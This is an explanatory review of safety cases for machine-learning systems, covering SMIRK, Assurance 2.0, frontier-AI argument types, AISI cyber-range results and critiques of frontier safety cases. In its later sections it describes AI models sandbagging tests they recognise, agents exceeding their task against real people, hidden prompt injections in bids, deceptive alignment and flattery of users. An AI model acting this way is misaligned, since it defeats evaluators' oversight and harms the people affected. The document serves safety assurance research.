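| Category | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement of the failure rate | Test drives | Nobody knows the exact mix of situations the car will meet. |
| 2. Evaluation of insufficiencies in the model | Tests of whether misses cluster, and of robustness to noise | The property tested may have little connection with harm. |
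| 3. Measures during operation | Comparing the camera's results with radar | Each check detects only some kinds of error. |
| 4. Measures during design | More varied training data, or a narrower operational design domain | Their effect has to show up in the first two categories. |

One category of evidence is usually not enough, so developers work through the categories repeatedly until the argument is convincing. If it never becomes convincing, they may have to restrict where the system operates. Burton describes the step from the model's measured properties to the failure rate in use as a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible.

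For measures that act during operation, the key quantity is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that a check catches. Suppose a car's detector misses people 1,000 times in a month, for a single frame in 990 cases and for a full second in the other ten. The car stores each person's last detected position, which is enough to bridge the one-frame lapses but not the longer ones. This measure has 99% coverage but fails to catch any of the ten dangerous lapses. Burton therefore requires developers to argue the effectiveness of such measures separately for each class of error.

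The same reasoning affects how to train the model. The system can check a false alarm, for example by testing whether the reported object moves as a person could, but a miss leaves it nothing to check, so finding one may take another sensor. Burton suggests it may be better to train a detector to miss few pedestrians and accept occasional false alarms that a later check can remove. This works only if the check does not also remove real pedestrians.

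### SMIRK: a complete public case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a full safety case for a learned component, together with its software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. They believe they were the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively without the involvement of AMLAS's developers.

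SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, called an anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and rules reject impossible results such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the object passes every check.

SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes for something else, the driver can do almost nothing. The anomaly detector is there to prevent the second hazard.

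Borg and colleagues deliberately chose easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a maximum of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. They generated 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures. Three figures appeared in the development data, two others in the internal test data and the remaining three, including the only child, in the verification data. This prevented the network from passing by recognising familiar figures.

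The table gives the results for the two networks together.

| Requirement | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| Misses in no more than 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.31% | 3.2% |
| False detections in no more than 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| At least two misses in no more than 1% of five-frame sequences, within 80 m | 0.24% | 2.3% |
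| Position correct to within 50 cm, within 80 m | Largest error 12.7 cm | Largest error 12.8 cm |

The first row understates the detector's performance because its percentages also count images without a pedestrian, which are about 4% of the total. In the verification data, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that had one.

The fourth requirement addresses clustering, and the verification result does not meet it as written. Borg and colleagues report it as satisfied because their results use a limit of 3% where the specification has 1%. This may be a mistake in one of the documents, but an assessor would have to ask which limit is right and what happens to a pedestrian in the other sequences. The discrepancy is visible only because the whole case is public.

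The misses were also far from independent. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 173 of 101,493 pedestrians in the internal test images. If these misses had been independent, about three of the 101,564 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 216 did. Most misses shared a cause, the pedestrian being partly hidden. This was true of 169 of the 191 pedestrians missed over all distances, although such pedestrians appeared in only 778 images. The detector missed 22% of them but only about one in 6,000 of the others.

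The designers added the anomaly detector for safety, but it made one of the two hazards much more likely, and the size of the increase became clear only in tests on unfamiliar human figures. In the verification data, the detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. In the internal test data, it had added only 20 misses. It probably rejected the new human figures because they looked unlike the three in the development data. SMIRK still met its limit on misses, and the trade-off may be right if unnecessary braking is dangerous enough.

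Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios that end in a collision unless SMIRK brakes, and in a randomly varied version of each. By the 3/p rule, even 50 successes in 50 independent runs would support only the claim that SMIRK fails in fewer than about 6% of such situations. They used another 13 scenarios, also with varied versions, to check that SMIRK does not brake for objects.

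The case leaves several other things unproved. The non-pedestrians in the tests were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which provide little evidence about how the network would handle a deer or a plastic bag. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples. The network isn't required to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. No evidence links the simulated images to a real camera, and the developers warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The people who formally inspected the requirements came from the organisations that wrote the paper. Even with these gaps, the case took 34 separate documents and data sets for one component on an empty road.

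### How to judge the argument itself

A safety case can have all its parts and still be unconvincing, so assessors need a way to judge the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, a case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. The steps of the argument should rest on established theories, and reviewers should argue against the case. Developers must respond to any doubt that would defeat a claim, called a defeater, by finding evidence that removes it, changing the system, or weakening the claim.

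For SMIRK, a reviewer might start with the claim that the system rarely misses pedestrians. One defeater is that misses cluster among people who are partly hidden. The developers could reply that such people soon come fully into view, and support this by showing how long each lapse lasts and how far the car travels during it. At 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres in a one-second lapse. If the remaining distance were too short to stop in, the defeater would stand, and the developers would have to lower the speed limit or add a sensor.

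Confidence in an argument also affects how much testing a system needs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, after n hours without a failure, someone who was already 95% confident that the system had no faults can expect about 10n more, ten times as many as someone with no prior opinion. They use this to justify introducing a system gradually, with each year's experience supporting the next year's use. An aircraft type might need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only for about 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. With strong prior confidence, the first year would require only 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks.

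The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this method when the confidence comes only from tests and accumulating experience, and points out that early users face more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face more risk but consider it tolerable if the prior confidence is justified. For conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding the design. They believe nobody can understand a neural network well enough to have that confidence, so the tenfold gain is not available for the network itself.

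It is also uncertain how much safety cases help in general. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence of their effectiveness as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### Defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby think strong confidence in the network can't be justified, so they want safety to depend on the system around it. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which treats careful training and testing as grounds for confidence in the model. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two. AMLAS relies a good deal on such evidence about the model, but it also requires the system to tolerate the model's errors.

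The approach follows the design of a nuclear power station, which has several layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a simple shutdown system stops it if the others fail. Only the shutdown system needs very strong assurance. The limitation system is useful because it makes expensive shutdowns rare.

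A self-driving car could have a similar arrangement, with one learned system that drives, a second that monitors for danger, and a conventional emergency brake as the last resort. Suppose the first system identifies a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake can't distinguish a box from a boulder and would stop the car abruptly. The second system can't identify the object either, but detects it early enough for the car to change lanes.

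The safety of this arrangement depends on what the last layer can detect. Suppose the learned systems put the car in danger once in 1,000 hours, and the brake fails in one of 10,000 dangerous situations. If the brake can respond to every kind of danger, the car has an accident about once in ten million hours. If it can respond to only 60% of them, the other 40% cause an accident about once in 2,500 hours, however reliable the brake is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions.

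A more capable guard could detect more dangers, but it would probably need machine learning, which brings back the original problem. A guard that uses the same picture of the surroundings as the main system is no help if a pedestrian is missing from that picture. Separate sensors and separately trained networks reduce this risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that their failures are independent. The guard and the main system could both fail in a situation like the Cruise accident, where a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the robotaxi. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation.

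SMIRK's radar could trigger the brakes without any learned component, but the car would then stop for cones and boxes. The network prevents these stops, but it sometimes also prevents braking for a person.

Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. An unmanned aircraft can have a conventional navigation system that takes over if it leaves its permitted airspace. A shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians among traffic. Such designs are among the strongest cases for defence in depth, but they give up some of what made machine learning attractive.

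The main objection is that general-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent of the brake or the shutdown system. Stopping a car usually makes it safer, and a guard can measure distance and speed. A guard for a language model would have to assess how its text will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which could come from someone improving their English or hiding plagiarism. They conclude that general rules built into such guards can provide weak assurance at most. Safeguards inside the model are no better, since they depend on the same understanding of the situation as the model's answers. A specific application is easier to guard. For example, a medical advice system does not need to cover chemical weapons, so its designers can block the subject. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend external checks and preparation for failures,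 but accept that neither provides strong assurance.

### Keeping the case valid after approval

A safety case describes a particular system in a particular environment, and both can change. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the case's assumptions during operation, such as assumptions about the amount of light, and to plan what happens if one stops being true. They must also log the erroneous outputs they expect and observe, so that they can design a response to each.

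Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tying this monitoring to claims in the safety case through safety performance indicators. If the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, a supporting claim might be that it stays at least a metre from them. The car can record every time it comes closer. Frequent breaches by one car may mean its sensors are dirty or faulty, whereas frequent breaches across the fleet suggest the design or the safety case is wrong. Because breaches are more common than collisions, they can give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

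In the warehouse, engineers could log each time the laser scanner stops the vehicle for something the camera had not reported. Someone would still have to check whether each object was a person or a pallet, but would not have to search millions of ordinary images for misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which repairing the faults that monitoring reveals significantly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. How quickly safety improves depends on how many different faults there are. One fleet might have 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses, while another might have 100,000 that each cause one in 100 billion. Both fleets fail once in a million uses, but after a billion uses, the first has probably revealed all its faults and the second only about 1% of them. Koopman, who devised the example,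 believes that driving is more like the second fleet, where each repair removes very little of the risk.

A repair to a learned component usually means retraining, which changes the system that the safety case describes. AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. Developers don't need to repeat all the work, but they have to know which evidence a change invalidates. For the warehouse vehicle, the record might look like this:

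| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the detector. | Miss rates, clustering, and how well the tracker bridges lapses | The hazard analysis and the brake tests |
| The owner fits a different camera. | The relevance of the training data, and all tests of the detector | The hazard analysis and the brake tests |
| The vehicle starts to work in a cold store. | The hazard analysis, the completeness of the data, and stopping distances on icy floors | Proofs about the control program |
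| The supplier changes the detector without notice. | The same as for retraining | Tests of the laser scanner and brake |

Habli and colleagues want safety cases to become "dynamic", meaning that people update them as evidence arrives and the system changes. Parts of some cases could adjust automatically. For example, a claim about the detector could depend on the number of scanner stops in the past week, and the vehicle could slow down if that number rose too high. Automation can detect that a known assumption has failed, but people still have to notice hazards missing from the case.

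Supplier updates are the hardest changes for an owner to manage. An update may improve average accuracy across all the supplier's customers but make the detector worse at recognising people in one warehouse's uniforms. If the detector runs on the supplier's servers, the owner may not learn of the change. The owner can require advance notice and the right to keep the old version as terms of the contract, and can test each new version on private images from the site, including video sequences.

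Engineers have faced a similar problem with bought-in software whose development they could not inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby say their approach closely resembles the methods developed for such software, which rely little on the component and surround it with conventional protection. A warehouse owner whose safety case depends on the scanner and brake can accept a new detector with few changes to the case, provided the detector cannot override the scanner or brake. If the case depends on the detector's miss rate, the owner should keep the vehicle away from people until the new detector has passed its tests.

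## Do the same categories fit general-purpose AI models?

A company can use one language model to answer customers, write software and score bids for a contract. The supplier didn't build the model for any of these jobs in particular, so nobody wrote a requirement like "identify pedestrians on or near the crossing". Most of the earlier framings assume a known task, and some of their categories change meaning without one.

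### No fixed task and no stable version

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines which assumptions of older safety cases fail for general-purpose AI models. Most of the team works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text that nobody has fully checked, and the basic objective is only to predict what comes next. The model's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is meant to operate in, then depends on the prompts, documents and tools that each customer adds. If one company lets the model draft payments and another lets it send them, they face very different risks from the same model.

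Another assumption is that engineers can list the hazards in advance. Developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities after training, and better prompts, further training or a new tool can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Engineers could overlook a hazard of the self-guided warehouse vehicle, but they could rule out hazards from tasks it couldn't perform, such as giving medical advice.

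There is also often no ground truth. No fact determines whether a bid deserves seven points or eight, whereas a photograph either contains a person or doesn't. Evaluators can compare the model with the people or software that did the job before, but often nobody had shown that they were safe either.

Finally, the supplier may change the model while customers are using it. If a warehouse's detector changes, the owner still has the laser scanner and the brake as safeguards, but a company that relies on a language model's judgement may have nothing similar.

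Lee and colleagues acknowledge that older safety cases deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. They think AI differs in where and when uncertainty arises, because much of it remains after the designers have finished.

A review of 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments included the SMIRK case and Burton's causal model. Studies that claimed a system was "no worse than" another often didn't state whether the other system had been assured. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, although these links matter more when the model changes.

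### Where does the system end?

Before assessing a system, engineers have to decide what belongs to it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this as drawing a boundary, usually with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside. If the boundary is too small, the safety case misses risks the designer is responsible for. If it is too large, the designer has to address risks nobody on the project can control.

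Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at York, argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. These questions belong to agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason.

The boundary of the blade machine is its casing, but the boundary of an AI agent could be drawn in several places. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) lists the weights, one running copy of the model, that copy with its memory and tools, and a group of copies that communicate. The choice affects what engineers would try to fix. For example, they could retrain the model to change its weights, or cut a shared communication channel to change only the group.

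Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, and each can spend up to £500 without approval. An assessor writing a safety case for one copy could correctly put its maximum loss at £500. But if the same misleading web page deceives every copy, the company could lose £500,000.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend a procedure that would catch this. Developers divide the whole system into subsystems, such as an agent together with a program that checks its output. They argue first that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one.

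The procedure still requires someone to identify the subsystems. This is easy for a model that scores bids and has no tools or memory. It is much harder when agents can start other agents or leave notes that later copies read, because the system's own actions then change which parts it includes. Long's objection is therefore more serious for autonomous agents than for most current uses of chatbots.

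Long points out that safety engineers also usually limit their claims to intended use and exclude deliberate attacks. For a general-purpose model, intended use covers almost anything a customer might reasonably ask, and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers. Claims limited in both ways could leave out much of the risk.

### What DeepMind meant by "assurance"

AI safety researchers had developed their own divisions of the problem. In 2018, the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used three categories:

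- Specification: does the system's objective express what its designers want?
- Robustness: does the system stay within safe limits when it meets unfamiliar inputs, errors or attacks?
- Assurance: can people understand and control the system while it operates?

The third category in DeepMind's scheme, assurance, covers monitoring (inspecting a system to understand and predict its behaviour) and enforcement (being able to restrict or interrupt it). Safety engineers use "assurance" much more broadly, to mean justified confidence in any property of a system. An off switch counts as assurance in DeepMind's scheme, but a safety engineer would call it a protective measure that itself needs assurance, such as evidence that it works and that somebody will press it in time.

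The difference can cause misunderstanding. A developer who reports good progress on assurance may mean that tools for inspecting the model have improved, while a regulator may conclude that the residual risk is close to acceptable.

DeepMind's "specification" category is close to the semantic gap, and its "robustness" category includes distribution shift. These categories were made for sorting research problems, and none covers the strength of a safety argument, so they are now mainly useful for understanding the vocabulary of AI safety research.

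### Four reasons why a model might be safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments themselves. Their four types give different reasons for believing that a model will not cause an unacceptable outcome.

- Inability: the model cannot cause the outcome, even if someone tries to make it do so.
- Control: the model could cause the outcome, but measures around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the outcome, but it will reliably behave as intended.
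- Deference: AI advisers judge that the model is safe, and their judgement is at least as credible as that of human experts.

The first two arguments, inability and control, roughly carry over to the blade machine. A blade too blunt to cut skin would support an inability argument, and the cover and brake support a control argument. A trustworthiness argument is like an employer's confidence that trained staff won't hurt anyone, although they could. A deference argument is like accepting an inspector's verdict without being able to check the reasoning behind it.

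This framing helps someone planning a safety case because each type of argument depends on different evidence. If an inability argument holds, the planner doesn't need to know how the model would behave if it had the ability. A trustworthiness argument depends on knowing how a capable model would behave, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to be confident about that.

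*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what an argument from a model's honesty would have to include. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Its argument has four claims: the model has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors.

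The first claim is the easiest to test. The second has the same role as the link between a detector's accuracy and the number of injuries, and a high debating score doesn't establish it. The third and fourth depend on what happens after release. The sketch identifies open research problems and presents the argument as potentially compelling only if researchers solve them.

The four types give little guidance on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. They were also designed for catastrophic outcomes, so they don't help much with a model that gives slightly worse advice to some customers than to others. Anyone making a case for that model would need to measure an ordinary harm and compare it with a benefit.

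### CSIRO's claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues offer a broader set of types that covers these everyday uses. The examples in the table are for an assistant that scores bids.

| Type of claim | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based, absolute | The system is acceptably safe for its purpose. | The assistant is safe for scoring bids. |
| Assertion-based, marginal | The system is at least as safe as something else. | The assistant is no worse than a second human reviewer. |
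| Constrained | The system is safe within stated limits. | The assistant is safe for written bids under £1 million. |
| Capability-limited by controls | The design prevents the system from doing something. | The assistant cannot send email. |
| Capability-limited by the model itself | The model lacks an ability or refuses to use it. | The assistant will not start tasks without instructions. |

An argument has to connect the claim to the evidence, and Lee and colleagues distinguish six types.

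| Type of argument | Why the claim should hold | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection together meet the criteria. | Design documents and checks on each layer |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than a baseline. | Benchmarks and controlled comparisons |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a recognised framework. | Risk models and statistical tests |
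| Causal | Developers found the cause of a failure and removed it. | Incident analysis and tests after the repair |
| Capability-oriented | The limits on what the system can do are effective. | Inspection of the controls and attempts to get past them |
| Normative | The system follows accepted standards. | Records of compliance |

The evidence falls into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, operating records, and analysis of the model's internal mechanisms. Lee and colleagues also describe the kind of reasoning each argument uses. For instance, the claim that software without network access can't send data out is a deduction, whereas a claim based on 1,000 good answers is a generalisation that the next answer could disprove.

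Lee and colleagues deliberately let the types overlap. An author building a case can use them as a list of options, and so see that a claim has only one kind of support or that an argument needs evidence nobody has collected.

The menu doesn't show which arguments are convincing. In one example, the argument is that a system is acceptable because it follows its developer's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on the second claim. In another, the argument is that a new model is acceptable because it scores as well on safety benchmarks as models already in wide use. This is reassuring only if those models are safe enough and the benchmarks measure the relevant harms.

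Lee and colleagues also put two different things in the last type of claim, a model's inability to do something and its trained refusal to do something it can do. The refusal depends on the training holding, and a user may find a wording that gets past it. Further training may also remove the refusal without teaching the model anything new. Under the four types of Clymer and colleagues, a model that refuses would need a trustworthiness argument.

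### Can an AI reviewer replace a human one?

Lee and colleagues apply their types to a government pilot. Two people normally score each bid independently, then settle any differences by discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaced one of the two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whose prompt contained the bid and the scoring rules. The designers chose not to train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with human reviewers by imitating them.

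No correct scores were available for comparison, so the safety case makes the marginal claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Both processes scored 200 synthetic bids. The inconsistency rate averaged 3.0% between the two human reviewers and was 2.8% between the human and the AI. Lee and colleagues also set an upper limit of 5% and report with 95% confidence that the new process stayed below it. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI review.

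The figures support a narrower conclusion. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the processes differ by less than half a bid. A process with a true inconsistency rate of 5% would also produce six or fewer inconsistencies in a sample of 200 about 12% of the time, so a result near 2.8% would not rule out that rate at the stated confidence. If the percentages are instead average score differences, their reliability depends on how much those differences vary from bid to bid.

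The limit also doesn't match the claim. A rate of 4.9% would pass, although it would be well above the human rate of 3.0%.

The main problem is that reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. If both reviewers are too impressed by confident writing, they will agree on the wrong winner. The figures also measure only consistency, while the claim covers safety and fairness too.

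A comparison with the old process can also miss hazards that the old process never had. For example, a bidder could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the AI to award full marks. Human reviewers wouldn't see it, and synthetic bids written in good faith wouldn't contain it. A marginal case therefore needs a separate analysis of new hazards.

The case study is still a useful example because its claim, baseline and limit are explicit enough to criticise. The government could improve the case by planting bids that contain known mistakes and hidden instructions, then measuring how often each process handles them correctly. That would provide some ground truth, even though most scores would remain a matter of judgement.

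### The inability argument meets stronger models

Inability was an attractive argument for early frontier models because many of them couldn't do the most dangerous things. In November 2024, Buhl, Korbak and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a template for arguing that a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks poses an acceptable risk. They worked at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

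The template breaks the main claim into smaller claims that tests can support. An author identifies ways the model could help cause serious harm, chooses tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model fails these tasks. The argument holds only if the tasks are no harder than the real attacks, since otherwise a model could fail the tasks and still be dangerous. The testers must also have tried hard to make the model succeed.

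AISI runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model became the first to beat a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted weaknesses.

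AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy and published the results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures in the table.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
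| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range had taken five months to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no staff or AI responding to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

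The results don't show that the models could break into any given company. But someone making an inability argument can't dismiss them just because the test conditions were favourable. If they reply that security staff would have stopped the attack, their argument depends on those staff and has become a control argument. The same is true if they rely on the models' safeguards. An inability claim has to hold without safeguards, so AISI was right to switch them off.

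OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for models that can attack well-defended targets with little or no human help. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but before it released GPT-6 Astra, it had already said it could not rule out that the new model had reached Critical. It thereby gave up the claim that the model lacked this ability, because a developer can't base an argument on the absence of an ability it can't rule out, even if nobody has proved that the ability exists.

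Narrower inability claims may still hold. The security testing company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A case that relied on the 140 unsolved challenges would need a plan for the possibility that the next model might solve some of them, or that the current one might if it were used better.

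GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the reasoning behind the 3/p rule lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 26%. If that chance were 26%, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same number of failures would be much more reassuring for a blade machine, because nobody is deliberately trying again.

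### When a model can recognise a test

Scale makes rare failures hard to find before release. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer warns that problems can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answer in 30,000 test conversations, its failure rate could still be close to one in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, that would mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers.

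Like any such limit, this one holds only if the tests represent actual use. A warehouse detector can't distinguish a test image from any other, but a language model may recognise that a conversation looks artificial and respond differently.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do otherwise. If it passes all 300,000 tests, only 30,000 of them are informative. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, even if those 30,000 tests represent real use perfectly. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves when unobserved. Testers usually don't know what share it recognises, so they can't correct the result with any confidence.

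A model that recognises it is being tested might also distort an inability test by deliberately doing worse than it can. Testers would then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake if the model responded the same way each time.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs that a model has noticed the test or is holding back. This evidence is weaker if the model can solve the problem without writing its reasoning down. If the written reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the model may never have considered deceiving the testers, or it may have considered it without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

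Tests can also cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. An engineer who times a brake on a workbench doesn't expect it to affect anything outside the test. A dangerous-capability test may need its own safety case, which testers have to write before they know what the model can do.

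### What carries over

Developers can still specify what a particular application should do. The government could require its AI reviewer to read only the bid and the scoring rules, give a reason for every score, and never contact a bidder. Engineers can implement some of these requirements in ordinary software and check them in the usual way.

Specification means something different for the underlying model, which has no single function to describe. Developers can list outcomes that must not happen, which resembles Rushby's idea of guaranteeing how badly a system can perform. Engineers could calculate that limit for Rushby's cargo-loading program, but not for a rule against helping attackers, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help one reader exploit it and another repair it.

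The role of data changes the most. A pedestrian detector's training images stand in for its detailed requirements, but a language model's training text contains much behaviour that nobody wants the model to copy, and there is no list of operating conditions for judging whether the text is complete. The aims of relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy still apply to the test set and to any data used to adapt the model to a particular job.

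A model trained on much of the public internet may have seen published tests and their answers, so buyers need private tests. They also have to control the documents they give the model when they use it. For example, a mistake in the scoring rules could change the result of every bid, even if nobody has retrained the model.

The statistics used in verification apply unchanged to general-purpose models, but it is harder to show that the trials are representative. Testers also have to look for abilities nobody requested, because a model can pass every check against its requirements and still be unsafe. Proof remains useful for the conventional software around the model, for example to show that the model can call only approved tools. Proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI would need a mathematical description of the world to prove much more than this.

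The method that transfers most directly is to trace how a model's errors could lead to harm and what else could prevent that harm. A company can do this for an assistant that drafts letters for a person to check, even if the company can't inspect the training data and doesn't know everything the model can do. The analysis becomes less reliable as the company gives the model more tools and removes the human check, because more of the possible harm then depends on abilities that nobody has tested.

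## What happened when AI developers began to write safety cases?

When developers and government institutes began to draft safety cases for frontier models, some safety engineers objected that the drafts used the term "safety case" but followed too little of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that these cases mostly justify a release by reporting that the developer found nothing wrong with the model at that point. Safety engineers also base their argument on the decisions people made throughout development, and they keep the case up to date until the system is retired.

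The paper compares this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in tests. Most of the confidence comes from earlier engineering decisions that made physical harm less likely.

The criticism also weakens one argument for using safety cases. Clymer and colleagues recommend them partly because other industries use them, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues make the same argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). If frontier developers don't adopt those industries' techniques, the industries' experience is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

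### What the safety engineers objected to

In the template for a cyber inability argument that Buhl and colleagues published in 2024, claim C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence sits directly beneath the claim, with no argument connecting them. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking tasks. A reader would still need reasons to believe that the tasks resemble real attacks and that better tools won't help the model succeed later. Reviewers can't challenge those reasons unless they are written down. The claim of "no risk" is also stronger than any number of failed attempts could support.

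Feakins, Habli and Morgan also find hazard identification inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues restrict their analysis to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard whatever the size of the harm, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it would count as one only once the expected damage passed the threshold. If the same flaw appeared in an assistant that books train tickets and in one that moves money between banks, an analysis that starts from catastrophes might examine only the second, although developers could have found and fixed the flaw more cheaply in the first.

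Developers with limited time can reasonably start with the worst outcomes, but their safety case should list the hazards it leaves out, such as psychological harm from models that flatter their users. Someone also has to decide which hazards belong on the list, which matters more if a regulator will judge the case.

The paper's third example is the "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewers read alongside the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that British defence authorities had already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. This objection is less convincing than the others. Rejecting risk cases as a replacement doesn't show that a document arguing the opposite side is useless, and safety engineers themselves recommend looking for counter-evidence.

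### A sketch built on two hazardous events

Feakins, Habli and Morgan offer their own sketch in Goal Structuring Notation. The top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch supports this by examining two hazardous events:

- Deceptive alignment: the model behaves as its developers want during training but has other aims.
- CBRN capabilities: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

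For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each stage. A safety case limited to release would cover only the controls at deployment.

In the paper's weapons example, the model has dangerous knowledge because its training text is too large for developers to remove all such material. They can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is imperfect. They can then add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk will remain, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay for further measures. The risk owner also has to accept that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

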